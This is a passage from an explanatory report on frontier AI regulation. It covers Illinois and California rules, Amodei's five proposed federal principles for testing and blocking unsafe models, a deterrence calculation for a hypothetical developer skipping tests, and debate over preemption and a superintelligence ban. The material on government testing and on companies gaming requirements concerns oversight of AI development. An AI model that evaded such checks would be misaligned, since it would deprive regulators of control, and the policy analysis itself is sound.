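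Exempting small developers protects newcomers from much of the paperwork, but the burden arrives suddenly when they cross the revenue threshold. If compliance cost $20 million a year, as in the earlier example, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 4% of it on compliance. Illinois gives a newly large developer 90 days before the audit requirement applies. Duties that increased gradually with revenue would be fairer to growing companies. But a small developer's model can be just as dangerous as a large one's, which is an argument for basing safety duties on capability and only the fees on revenue.

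### Proposals to go beyond disclosure

In June 2026 Amodei argued that transparency was not enough, as TRT Haber's *Anthropic Üst Yöneticisi Amodei'den yapay zeka için bağlayıcı düzenleme çağrısı* reports. He wanted frontier models to undergo mandatory technical tests, as aircraft do, and the government to be able to block or withdraw those that failed. On 30 November he set out five principles for a federal law, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describe:

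- Developers would assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Evaluators would have access similar to an employee's.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve its successors.
- Once a model's capabilities passed certain limits, further training or use could depend on matching improvements in safeguards.

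The power to block a model could deter carelessness much better than a small fine, because a ban takes away the time the developer hoped to gain. Suppose again that Larkfield can save three weeks by skipping tests. If discovery meant an eight-week ban on release, skipping them would lose time on average when the chance of discovery, d, exceeded 3/8, or 37.5%. At d = 10%, the ban would have to last more than 30 weeks. These figures do not depend on the developer's revenue, so they apply equally to a start-up and Google.

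A waiting period that bound every American developer would also put each of them at less of a competitive disadvantage than a voluntary one. Anthropic is trying only 14 days on its own, while Amodei wants 60 to 90 for everyone. Chinese developers would not have to wait, which is partly why he also asks for stricter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

thezvi supports audited risk reports but doubts that lawmakers could write a requirement that xAI or Meta would find hard to game if they chose to. Testing has a similar weakness if nobody specifies what counts as failing. Some lawmakers consider the whole approach too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. A ban would still require someone to find out what companies were training and how capable it was, so it would not remove the problem of verification.

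Federal testing before release is still voluntary. According to Latham & Watkins, President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that created a voluntary government review of new frontier models. A careless developer can decline the review, and doing so would hurt it only if the government published who had taken part and customers cared about participation.

A federal law could also weaken the state ones. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* notes that Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. Amodei now says a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, unlike the draft bill that Wiblin criticised Anthropic for circulating. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if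 they followed every rule.

Illinois will let developers follow a future federal law instead of its own, but only if that law requires equivalent incident reports and independent audits. Congress could still override that condition. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), but Trump, who prefers voluntary commitments, could veto a stricter bill.
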